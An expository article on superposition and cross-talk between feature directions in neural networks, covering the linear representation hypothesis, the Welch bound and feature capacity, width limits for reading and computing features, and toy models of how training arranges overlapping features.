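# Cross-talk between internal representations in neural networks, and the unintended associations it causes

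## Features, shared directions and cross-talk

Cross-talk occurs in an artificial neural network when the network stores two properties of its input along partly shared internal directions. An input with one property then also registers weakly as having the other. Most papers call this interference, and researchers have mainly treated it as an obstacle to understanding how a network works. It could also provide a mechanism for some links between inputs and outputs that nothing in the training data supports, though how many of these links it explains is not yet known.

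### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. A list of m activations is a vector, or a point in m-dimensional space, and m is the layer's width. A language model turns each word or word fragment (a "token") into a vector, then revises it layer by layer.

The single numbers in these vectors often have no obvious meaning, so researchers who try to work out what a network computes look at directions in the space instead. They use the word *feature* for a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature i has its own direction w_i, and the hidden state h of the layer is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value f_i of its feature:

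h = Σ f_i w_i

An absent feature has the value 0 and contributes nothing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised the hypothesis in this form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They stressed that only the last step is linear. Whether a text is in French may be a complicated function of its letters, but once the network has computed the answer, it adds that answer to h as a multiple of w_i.

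The best-known evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if the difference between male and female were a fixed direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that such analogies work less consistently than this example suggests. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of them on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. Results also depend heavily on choosing the right feature. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. The classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone".

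There are also counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric rings. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, therefore looks false. The weak version, that some features are directions, still stands, although Lee and colleagues object, with some justification, that almost nothing could refute it. The weak version is enough for an account of cross-talk. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a claim about certain features requires only that those features be linear.

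### Signal and cross-talk

A stored feature is useful only if a later layer can get at its value. The simplest way is a weighted sum of the activations, which is what an ordinary neuron computes before it applies its nonlinear function. Write the weights as a vector v_i. The readout of feature i is then the inner product ⟨v_i, h⟩: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. Putting the sum for h into this expression splits it in two:

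⟨v_i, h⟩ = ⟨v_i, w_i⟩ f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨v_i, w_j⟩ f_j

The term with f_i is the signal. Everything under the summation sign is cross-talk, the contribution of all the other features that happen to be active. (Shi and colleagues add a further term for whatever part of h the features leave out.)

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "French" along w_1 = (1, 0) and "dog" along w_2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and they overlap, meaning that their inner product, here 0.6, is not zero. An English sentence about a dog has f_1 = 0 and f_2 = 1, so the hidden state is (0.6, 0.8) and a readout along w_1 gives 0.6, all of it cross-talk. If a later layer raises the probability of French words whenever this readout exceeds 0.5, it will do so for the English sentence. A French sentence about a dog gives a readout of 1.6, of which 1 is signal and 0.6 is cross-talk.

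With only these two features, a readout that doesn't point along the feature's own direction can remove the cross-talk. The readout v_1 = (1, −0.75) has an inner product of 1 with w_1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with w_2, although the two feature directions overlap as much as before. But if we add a third feature, "recipe", along w_3 = (0.6, −0.8), this readout picks up 1.2 from every recipe, which is worse than the original cross-talk. No nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to both w_2 and w_3, so every linear readout of "French" will confuse it with at least one of the other features.

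The overlap between two directions is fixed by the geometry, but cross-talk also depends on the input. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) account for this by multiplying three quantities: the overlap of the two directions, how often their features are active together, and the average product of the features' strengths when they are. Two directions that overlap heavily still score zero if their features never occur on the same input. The measure suits its purpose of describing how the parts of a reconstructed hidden state add up, but it would miss the English dog example, where a single active feature is enough to produce a false reading of "French" while "French" is absent.

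Cross-talk can sometimes be helpful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then rebuild lists of the words that occur in passages of text. In the compressed code, "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas", which helped reconstruction because the two words tend to occur together.

### Superposition

Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which a network can still read them back. Prieto and colleagues define it by two conditions on a set of features. The features must overlap, meaning that each has a nonzero inner product with at least one other in the set. They must also be recoverable, meaning that a single decoder (a fixed procedure that estimates the feature values from h) accounts for nearly all of the variance of every feature in the set, within a tolerance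 the researcher picks.

How well features can be recovered depends heavily on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and they point in opposite directions, so h = f_1 − f_2. A linear decoder can never explain more than half the variance of either feature. A decoder with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, can read f_1 as ReLU(h) and f_2 as ReLU(−h). It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel to h = 0 and the decoder outputs zero for both.

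If each feature is active independently with probability p, the failure happens with probability p², and the share of variance explained is 1 − p/(1 − p). At p = 0.01, that means one failure in 10,000 inputs and about 99% of the variance explained. Features that are rarely active are called sparse, and this arrangement works well because the features are sparse. The example also shows that when a linear classifier scores poorly on a feature, the feature is not necessarily missing from the network.

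Usage of the term "superposition" varies a little. Elhage and colleagues apply it only when features outnumber dimensions, but the two conditions can also hold for a smaller set of features. The distinction matters for cross-talk because a linear readout can in principle remove the interference from every other feature when there are spare dimensions, but cannot do so for all features at once when they outnumber the dimensions.

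### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have found neurons in image models that fire on both poetry and dice, for example. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an idea of how common such neurons are in the language model GPT-2, where short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons. One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to serve more than one feature.

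A rotation shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition or cross-talk. Suppose "French" lies along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° takes them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, and anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features don't overlap, and a readout along the new "French" direction returns the value of "French" unaffected by "dog".

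Real networks may be less prone to such rotations, because their nonlinear functions act on one neuron at a time, which gives the neuron axes a special status. Training may still stop at a solution that performs well but mixes features unnecessarily. The essay's author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons, which seems a fair guess, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of cross-talk.

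### Estimating the features of a trained network

All these examples depend on knowing the directions. Elhage and colleagues knew them in their toy models because they made up the features themselves and fed them to the network as data. No list of features exists for a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate them from the model's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Its encoder takes a hidden state h and computes a much longer list of numbers, z = σ(Eh + b), where E is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as Dz. Each column of the matrix D is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z is the estimated value of that feature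 on the current input. Training brings Dz closer to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Dz then resembles the sum h = Σ f_i w_i, with the learned columns of D in place of the unknown directions w_i.

One direction found by dictionary learning in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and as Lee and colleagues recount, turning it up steers the model's text towards the bridge. So at least some dictionary entries causally affect what the model writes.

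The dictionaries are also not fully reliable. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Dictionary entries are only estimates of the network's own features, so an overlap between two entries may not mean that the features themselves overlap.

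### Where the thesis comes from

Long before language models, neuroscientists and early connectionists discussed the idea that a network could share its units among many items, which they called distributed representation. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) revisits Simon Thorpe's 1989 example of ways to encode coloured shapes. Four shapes and four colours make sixteen possible objects. A "local" code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object, while a dense code uses only four, treating them as binary digits.

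The dense code's saving comes with two limitations. A later neuron generally cannot use a weighted sum to pick out a single colour or shape, and the scheme works only when one object appears at a time. Features that are sparse but can still occur together fall between these extremes. They leave many combinations unused, and in Olah's account a network can use that room to fit additional features.

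Another source of this idea is sparse coding, which describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in the 1990s. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied it to word vectors and proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for its separate senses. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues added a direct demonstration that small trained networks, with features known in advance, stored more features than they had dimensions.

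The thesis that grew out of this work makes three claims:

1. A layer of limited width that stores more features than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap.
2. Training removes only the overlap that costs loss, the measure of error that training drives down.
3. The remaining overlap shows up as accidental associations, links from inputs to outputs that the training data does not support.

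If a network stores more linear features than it has dimensions, geometry forces some of them to overlap. The claim that training can leave the resulting noise in place needs a different kind of support, because it depends on a trade-off. Elhage and colleagues argue that when features are sparse, the gain from storing one more can outweigh the noise it adds, so a network can reach a low loss without removing the noise.

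Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat unwanted connections between features as a central problem for explaining a network's behaviour in general, rather than on one example at a time. But it is hard to establish that an association is accidental, because one that looks absurd to a person may still reflect something in the data. Image collections carry traces of particular cameras and editing software, and large text collections contain many regularities that help to predict the next word but that no human reader would notice.

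## Why a finite width forces feature directions to overlap

An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer that stores more than m features as directions must let at least two of them overlap. This does not determine how much overlap there must be, or whether it could be confined to a few pairs. A result from frame theory, which goes back to a 1974 paper by Welch, gives the minimum overlap.

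### The minimum overlap

Suppose the d feature directions w_1, …, w_d all have length 1. Let G be the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. Its diagonal entries are all 1, and the others are the overlaps. The proof, which Shi and colleagues give in brief, uses the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which G stretches space along its principal axes.

1. The eigenvalues of G add up to its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is d.
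2. G equals WᵀW, where W has the d directions as its columns and only m rows. Its rank is therefore at most m, and at most m eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_m differ from zero.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (λ_1 + … + λ_m)² ≤ m(λ_1² + … + λ_m²). The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least d²/m.
4. In a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. The diagonal of G accounts for d of this sum, which leaves at least d²/m − d for the overlaps.

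The result is a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² ≥ d(d − m)/m

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so it has d(d − 1) terms. The largest term cannot be smaller than the average, which gives the Welch bound on the largest single overlap:

max |⟨w_i, w_j⟩| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

For example, with five directions in a plane (d = 5, m = 2), the squared overlaps must total at least 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. If the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each has two neighbours at 72°, with an overlap of 0.31, and two more distant partners at 144°, with an overlap of −0.81. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.5, and all five contribute exactly 7.5, the minimum. The Welch bound is less tight here because it only requires the largest overlap to be at least 0.61 in absolute value, while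 the pentagon's is 0.81. No five directions in a plane can have a largest overlap below 0.81, because some two of the lines through them must cross at 36° or less.

In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the total squared overlap is at least 90,000. This is spread over almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the typical overlap (the square root of the average squared overlap) is at least 0.03. Random directions would have a typical overlap of 1/√m, or about 0.032, so even the best arrangement is only slightly better than a random one. Increasing the number of features to a million raises the minimum typical overlap only from 0.0300 to 0.0316.

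### Feature capacity

The overlap need not fall equally on all features. Scherlis and colleagues introduced a measure of how it is distributed in 2022, the capacity of a feature:

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩²

Here ‖w_i‖ is the length of w_i, and the sum includes j = i. For directions of length 1, the capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the others. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and each feature in the pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Elhage and colleagues call the same measure feature dimensionality, and one can read it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself.

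The five capacities in the pentagon add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general they cannot add up to more than m. To see why, let S = WWᵀ, which has m rows and m columns. The denominator of C_i equals w_iᵀSw_i. Cauchy–Schwarz gives ‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀSw_i)(w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i), so C_i is at most w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i. Adding this up over all features gives the trace of S⁻¹S, which is the m-by-m identity matrix, and its trace is m. (If the directions do not span the whole space, S has no inverse, but the same argument works inside the subspace they do span and gives a smaller limit.)

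A layer therefore has a fixed total capacity to divide among its features. In the layer with 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, an even split gives each feature a capacity of 0.1 and squared overlaps that add up to 9. Suppose the network reserves 500 dimensions for 500 important features. The other 9,500 must then share the remaining 500 dimensions, and their squared overlaps add up to 18 each on average. This raises the total for the layer from 90,000 to at least 171,000. How training divides the capacity depends on the data and the loss. Capacity describes only the geometry, as Shi and colleagues stress, so a feature with a low capacity may still be easy to read back.

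### Why an overlap of 0.03 can matter

An overlap of 0.03 between two features usually has a negligible effect, but a readout adds up the contributions of all the active features. If all 10,000 features vary independently and by the same amount, a readout along a feature's own direction has a mean squared error of nine times the feature's variance, which is worse than always guessing the feature's average value.

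The best possible linear readout reduces this error tenfold, to 0.9 times the variance. But when the directions are evenly spread, this readout is just the original one multiplied by 0.1, so it shrinks the signal as much as the cross-talk.

The layer is usable only if few features are active at once. Suppose 30 features are active, each with value 1. If their overlaps with an absent feature all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.9, nearly as much as a real signal. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the typical cross-talk is 0.03 × √30, or about 0.16. However, 9,970 features are absent. If the cross-talk follows a bell curve, about a dozen of them will have a readout above 0.5, and a later layer with a threshold of 0.5 will treat them as present.

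### How wide a layer must be to read its features back

A layer can hold exponentially many feature directions in its width if the only requirement is that each pair overlaps little. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard construction that sets every entry of each direction to 1/√m or −1/√m at random, where m is the number of dimensions. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). With 1,000 dimensions, this bound guarantees that there is a set of about 22,000 directions in which no two overlap by more than 0.2. With 2,000 dimensions, it guarantees a set of about 485 million.

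Even when each pairwise overlap is small, the overlaps can add up and make readouts inaccurate. Garg and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition, in which each feature has one fixed linear readout whose error must stay below a tolerance ε. This must hold for every input with at most k active features, where feature values lie between −1 and 1.

Their upper bound follows from keeping every overlap below ε/k, so that the interference from k active features adds up to no more than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the random construction shows that, for a fixed ε, a width of order k² log d is sufficient.

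The lower bound is harder to prove, because a readout v_i need not point along w_i, so showing that the feature directions overlap isn't enough. The proof therefore uses the matrix VᵀW, whose entries are the inner products of readouts with feature directions. Its diagonal must be close to 1 and its rank is at most m. By a theorem of Alon, such a matrix has at least one large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features, which shows that each such subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that there are many interfering pairs, so some readout picks up at least 2k other features. At least k of these contribute with the same sign, and an input on which exactly k of those are active pushes the error above ε. Ruling this out requires a width of at least order (k²/log k) · log(d/k),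 which nearly matches the upper bound.

The same limit applies even when each feature is either present or absent and the readout only has to decide which. Adding an offset and a ReLU doesn't help, since an increasing function cannot separate the two cases if their linear readout values overlap. The ReLU that read two sparse features from a single dimension failed in rare cases, whereas Garg and colleagues require a readout that never fails.

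A more powerful decoder needs much less width. Sparse optimisation finds the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the hidden state h. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that this method can exactly recover every input with at most k active features from a width of order k log(d/k). Ignoring the logarithms, a tenfold increase in k requires about ten times the width, compared with about a hundred times for a fixed linear readout.

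These results require suitable directions, and random ones are usually suitable. Three unit vectors at 120° in a plane are not, even though they are as far apart as possible. They add up to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same hidden state as an input with none active, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

Exponential capacity also depends on the number of active features, k, staying small as the total number of features, d, grows. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, about pd features are active at once, and sparse recovery needs a width of order pd · log(1/p). The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width, as Elhage and colleagues noted, although more features fit per dimension when each is active less often.

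A guarantee for every possible input may be stricter than necessary. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. A linear readout then succeeds with high probability at a width of order k log d, rather than k² log d. For 10,000 features with 30 active, a tolerance of 0.5, a failure probability of 1% and no noise, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 3,500. The random construction of Garg and colleagues would need about 166,000 dimensions to cover every set of 30 features, although 10,000 would be enough to give each feature its own dimension. Their guarantee starts to save width only when there are far more features than k².

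Vompa's result seems closer to how a network ordinarily works, since a network has to do well on typical inputs. The result doesn't rule out unusual combinations of features on which the readout fails badly. It also assumes that directions are drawn uniformly at random and independently of the feature values, which training doesn't guarantee, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Simulations with up to 4,096 features and 24 active at once agreed well with a bell-curve approximation when failures were rare, but they also used random directions.

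It is also unknown whether trained networks use anything like sparse optimisation. A single layer cannot run it, but Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can implement similar iterative decoders. Replacing a sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder with an iterative one raised the variance explained from 70% to about 76% on activations from CLIP, an image model, but left it at 99.9% on the language model Qwen3-4B. The improvement on CLIP suggests that a one-step readout misses some recoverable information, but not that CLIP itself recovers it.

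### Computing takes more width than storing

A network also has to combine its features, for instance to detect text that is both in French and about a dog, and write the results back into shared directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this computation limits the number of features much more than storage does.

Their argument is based on counting bits. If an architecture's weights can be set to rearrange d features into any of the d! possible orders, they must hold at least log₂(d!) bits, which is roughly d log₂ d. A square layer of width m has m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must grow at least as fast as d log d. A single layer of eight-bit weights needs a width of at least about 1,500 to rearrange a million features.

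The same reasoning covers logical ANDs of pairs of features. A network needs a width of at least order √(d′ log d′) to compute d′ such ANDs, so a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m of them. Storing d′ features without computing them takes a width of only order log d′, which is exponentially smaller. This gap remains even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below one half.

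Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches this limit. In the simplest version, they assign each AND a random subset of neurons and connect both of its inputs to all of them. Each neuron has an offset of −1, so one active input leaves it at zero and two switch it on. Because the subsets overlap, this produces weak false activations in other ANDs' neurons. The network then averages over each subset and applies a threshold, which removes them completely.

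The construction assumes that features are either on or off and that at most two are active at once. Allowing k active features multiplies the required network size by a factor that includes k · 2^k, or about 10,000 at k = 10. The lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers and outputs in a specified order. Shi and colleagues note that this bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, and that a single function from the family may need a much smaller network.

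*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the AND of every pair among d features at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and switches on when at least two of them are active. A readout finds the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. The network's width grows only as √d, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. This is less than Adler and Shavit's bound would require for that many ANDs, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because the task is always the same and so the weights don't have to specify it.

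These rates hold for very large d and a fixed number of active features, and they can be misleading at realistic sizes. For inputs that each have their own neuron, the required width is of order log⁸ d. This grows slowly with d, but Shi and colleagues calculate that it comes to about 25 billion at a million features, which is far wider than any existing layer.

Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which lets a network of width m emulate a logical circuit of width about m^1.5 on nearly all sparse inputs. They estimate informally that a network can store and compute with around m² features. Both this estimate and Adler and Shavit's bound suggest that a layer with 1,000 dimensions could use at most something like a million features. Even a million features would bring the typical overlap close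 to its ceiling of 0.032.

### What width does not decide

All of these bounds depend on the network keeping more features than it has dimensions. Training could instead lead it to drop the less useful ones. It seems plausible that large language models do keep more features than dimensions. Adler and Shavit note that dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet found about twelve million interpretable features, and that the researchers thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Language models with public designs have layers with thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. Several dictionary entries can represent the same feature, but the count would have to be hundreds of times too high to change the conclusion.

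The geometry does not determine which concepts overlap. If "French" and "recipe" swapped directions, the total overlap would stay the same. The data or chance events in training must therefore explain why two particular concepts are linked.

Feature directions can overlap heavily without causing proportionate cross-talk. Garg and colleagues construct an example by starting with nearly orthogonal directions and adding the same long vector a to all of them, so that the features point in almost the same direction. Each readout is the feature's original direction plus another long vector b. Because b is nearly orthogonal to a, each readout still recovers its own feature accurately. This construction requires long vectors. If all the feature and readout vectors have length close to 1, accurate readouts again require nearly orthogonal features. The lower bound on width covers both cases because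 it concerns the overlap between readouts and other features' directions, which no choice of vectors can avoid.

Features can also share neurons when the network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with at least as many neurons as features. Exactly one feature was active on each input, and a penalty on the activations favoured using few neurons. The penalty pulls all weights towards zero equally, while the benefit of representing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until only one neuron represents the feature.

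A feature usually ends up represented by the neuron that happened to respond most strongly to it before training. With m neurons, two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, so we should expect about d²/(2m) such collisions among d features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 50. If both features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens about half the time, the ReLU on the output prevents interference and both features keep the neuron. The experiments matched this prediction. Shared neurons should disappear only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

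The two features on a shared neuron point in exactly opposite directions, so their overlap is −1, the largest possible in magnitude. The layer was wide enough to make all its features orthogonal, so its width did not force this overlap. But the result may depend heavily on the set-up. A commenter on the report pointed out that the two features never occur together in the training data, so sharing a neuron does no harm, and predicted that the effect would shrink or vanish if features could be active at the same time. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the assumption needed testing. The penalty on activations is also uncommon in ordinary training, and the report leaves open whether other sources of competition between neurons would have the same effect.

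## How training lowers the cost of overlap

A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions orthogonal. The harm this causes depends on which features overlap, the sign of each overlap, and how the next layer processes the result. Training can change all three. Most of the evidence comes from networks small enough that researchers can work out the best arrangement by hand and compare it with the one training produces.

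### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a network that compresses a list of d feature values into m numbers and then tries to restore the list. The hidden state is h = Wf, where column i of W is the feature direction w_i, and the output is

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

The readout uses the same directions as the storage, so the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps. Each output also has its own offset b_i, called a bias. In the training data, each feature is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

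Σ I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how heavily an error on feature i counts.

One experiment trained small models to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before it. A model without a ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the data. A model with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As features became active less often, it began to store additional ones along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and sharing spread only gradually to the most important ones.

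A feature can have its own dimension, share one with other features, or not be represented at all. Elhage and colleagues mapped where each outcome occurs, using what they call phase diagrams. The name comes from the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest phase diagram is for a layer with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p. If the layer stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, it makes an error of 1 whenever the second is active, so the expected squared error is p.

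If the layer stores both features in opposite directions, a ReLU readout fails only when both are active, as in the earlier example. This happens with probability p² and causes an error of 1 on each feature, so the total expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, this is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature.

If the network outputs 0 for a dropped feature, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping whenever p is below 1/2. But the bias lets the network output the feature's average value instead, which Shi and colleagues note is a better guess. This reduces the loss from dropping to p(1 − p), so sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 1/3.

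Sparsity would not help without the ReLU. Whenever one feature was active alone, the output for the other would be −1 instead of 0. Placing the two features in opposite directions would therefore give a total loss of 2p, twice the loss from dropping one feature, however small p is.

Whether sharing is better than dropping a feature also depends on importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, with I at most 1, dropping the second adds Ip to the loss and sharing adds (1 + I)p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss only if p is below I/(1 + I). This limit is 0.5 for equally important features but only about 0.09 for I = 0.1, because each collision also damages the more important feature. The limits double if there is no bias and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model's data, because two active features then rarely cancel completely.

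Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of I (from 0.1 to 10) and p (from 0.01 to 1). The results broadly matched the diagram they had calculated, including its sharp boundaries. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p and I, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches abruptly where the losses of two arrangements cross. A small change in how often a feature occurs can therefore determine whether the network stores it at full strength or not at all.

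The calculated diagram compares only three arrangements, which the researchers picked in advance. In a comment published with the original work and cited by Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath reports an exact calculation for the version without a bias, which shows another arrangement. When both features are common and important, they can share a direction, each with a weight of about 0.71, so the network keeps only a blend of the two.

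### Three features in a plane

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, which makes the overlap between any two of them −1/2. When only one feature is active, with a positive value t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so the output matches the input exactly for every t.

If two features are active with value 1, each has a readout of 0.5 and the absent one has −1, so the network identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the output is blank. Shi and colleagues add that this last error has no upper limit, because equally active features cancel however strong they are.

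For on/off features, these errors add up to an expected error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, or about 0.0039 at p = 0.05. If one feature instead has its own dimension and the other two point in opposite directions, the expected error is 0.005. The triangle's expected error is lower whenever p is below 1/3, even though it sometimes loses all three features at once. Training minimises the average error, so it can lead to an arrangement with a worse worst case.

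The same kind of structure appeared in larger toy models. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and the groups were orthogonal to one another. Each feature therefore received cross-talk only from the few others in its group, so several contributions were less likely to add up. In one network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, individual features jumped between arrangements during training, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did.

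Elhage and colleagues think these tidy shapes may well be partly a peculiarity of their model. Shi and colleagues offer some support for this view, reporting that a toy model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features, while the ReLU model forms small groups.

### What a negative bias costs

A ReLU removes negative cross-talk without changing the signal, but some arrangements of features also produce positive cross-talk. In the pentagon, an active feature gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 lowers this to zero but also lowers a real signal from 1 to 0.69.

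The network can compensate by making its directions longer. If their squared length is 1.45, a feature with value 1 produces a readout of 1.45 for itself and 0.45 for its neighbours, and a bias of −0.45 turns these into 1 and 0. This restores only full-strength signals, since a feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28 and any value below 0.31 becomes 0. In the pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained, the biases were slightly negative and the directions were longer than 1.

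Networks can also cancel positive cross-talk selectively. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network that learned to compute the absolute values of its inputs with fewer neurons than inputs. Where one neuron falsely raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the ReLU at the output then set it to zero. Unlike a bias, this correction applies only when the feature that causes the false reading is active.

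### Cross-talk from one active feature and from two

All these methods work best when only one of the overlapping features is active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls cross-talk in this case "alternating interference" and cross-talk when both features are active "simultaneous interference".

Suppose two on/off features, A and B, have directions of length 1 and an overlap of 0.3. The readout of A is 1 when only A is active, 0.3 when only B is active and 1.3 when both are. A bias and a ReLU can easily separate 1 from 0.3. It is harder to output 0 for 0.3 and the same value for 1 and 1.3, because that takes a function that rises and then levels off, and a ReLU keeps rising.

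Alternating and simultaneous interference also differ in how often they occur. If two features are each active independently with a small probability p, the chance that exactly one is active is about 2p, while the chance that both are is p². The benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p. Making features rarer therefore barely changes the balance between this benefit and the harm from alternating interference, but it makes simultaneous interference negligible. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether a network uses superposition depends mostly on the harm from simultaneous interference. This seems right if a nonlinear function can filter out the alternating kind. Without a ReLU, alternating interference alone can make sharing worse than dropping a feature.

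Features that never occur together cannot interfere with each other simultaneously. For example, the last two words of a text cannot be both "social security" and "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 such compounds in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The neurons they found also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Different unrelated phrases activate each neuron, so phrases other than "social security" rarely activate all three strongly.

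One theoretical construction for packing many word sequences into few dimensions requires large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's fully connected layers. This suggests that early layers filter out cross-talk much as the toy models do, but the evidence is indirect, since a layer could have such weights for other reasons.

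### Separate directions for important features

When a feature matters a great deal, even rare collisions can outweigh the benefit of storing another feature in the same space. Shi and colleagues review Scherlis and colleagues' analysis of a quadratic toy model, in which the most important features get their own dimensions, the least important are not represented, and those in between can share dimensions. Sharing helps in this model only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. An on/off feature meets this condition if it is active on fewer than about 21% of inputs.

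How often a feature occurs also affects how much space it gets. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and changed the frequency of one. When that feature became more common, the others moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, and below a certain frequency the network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

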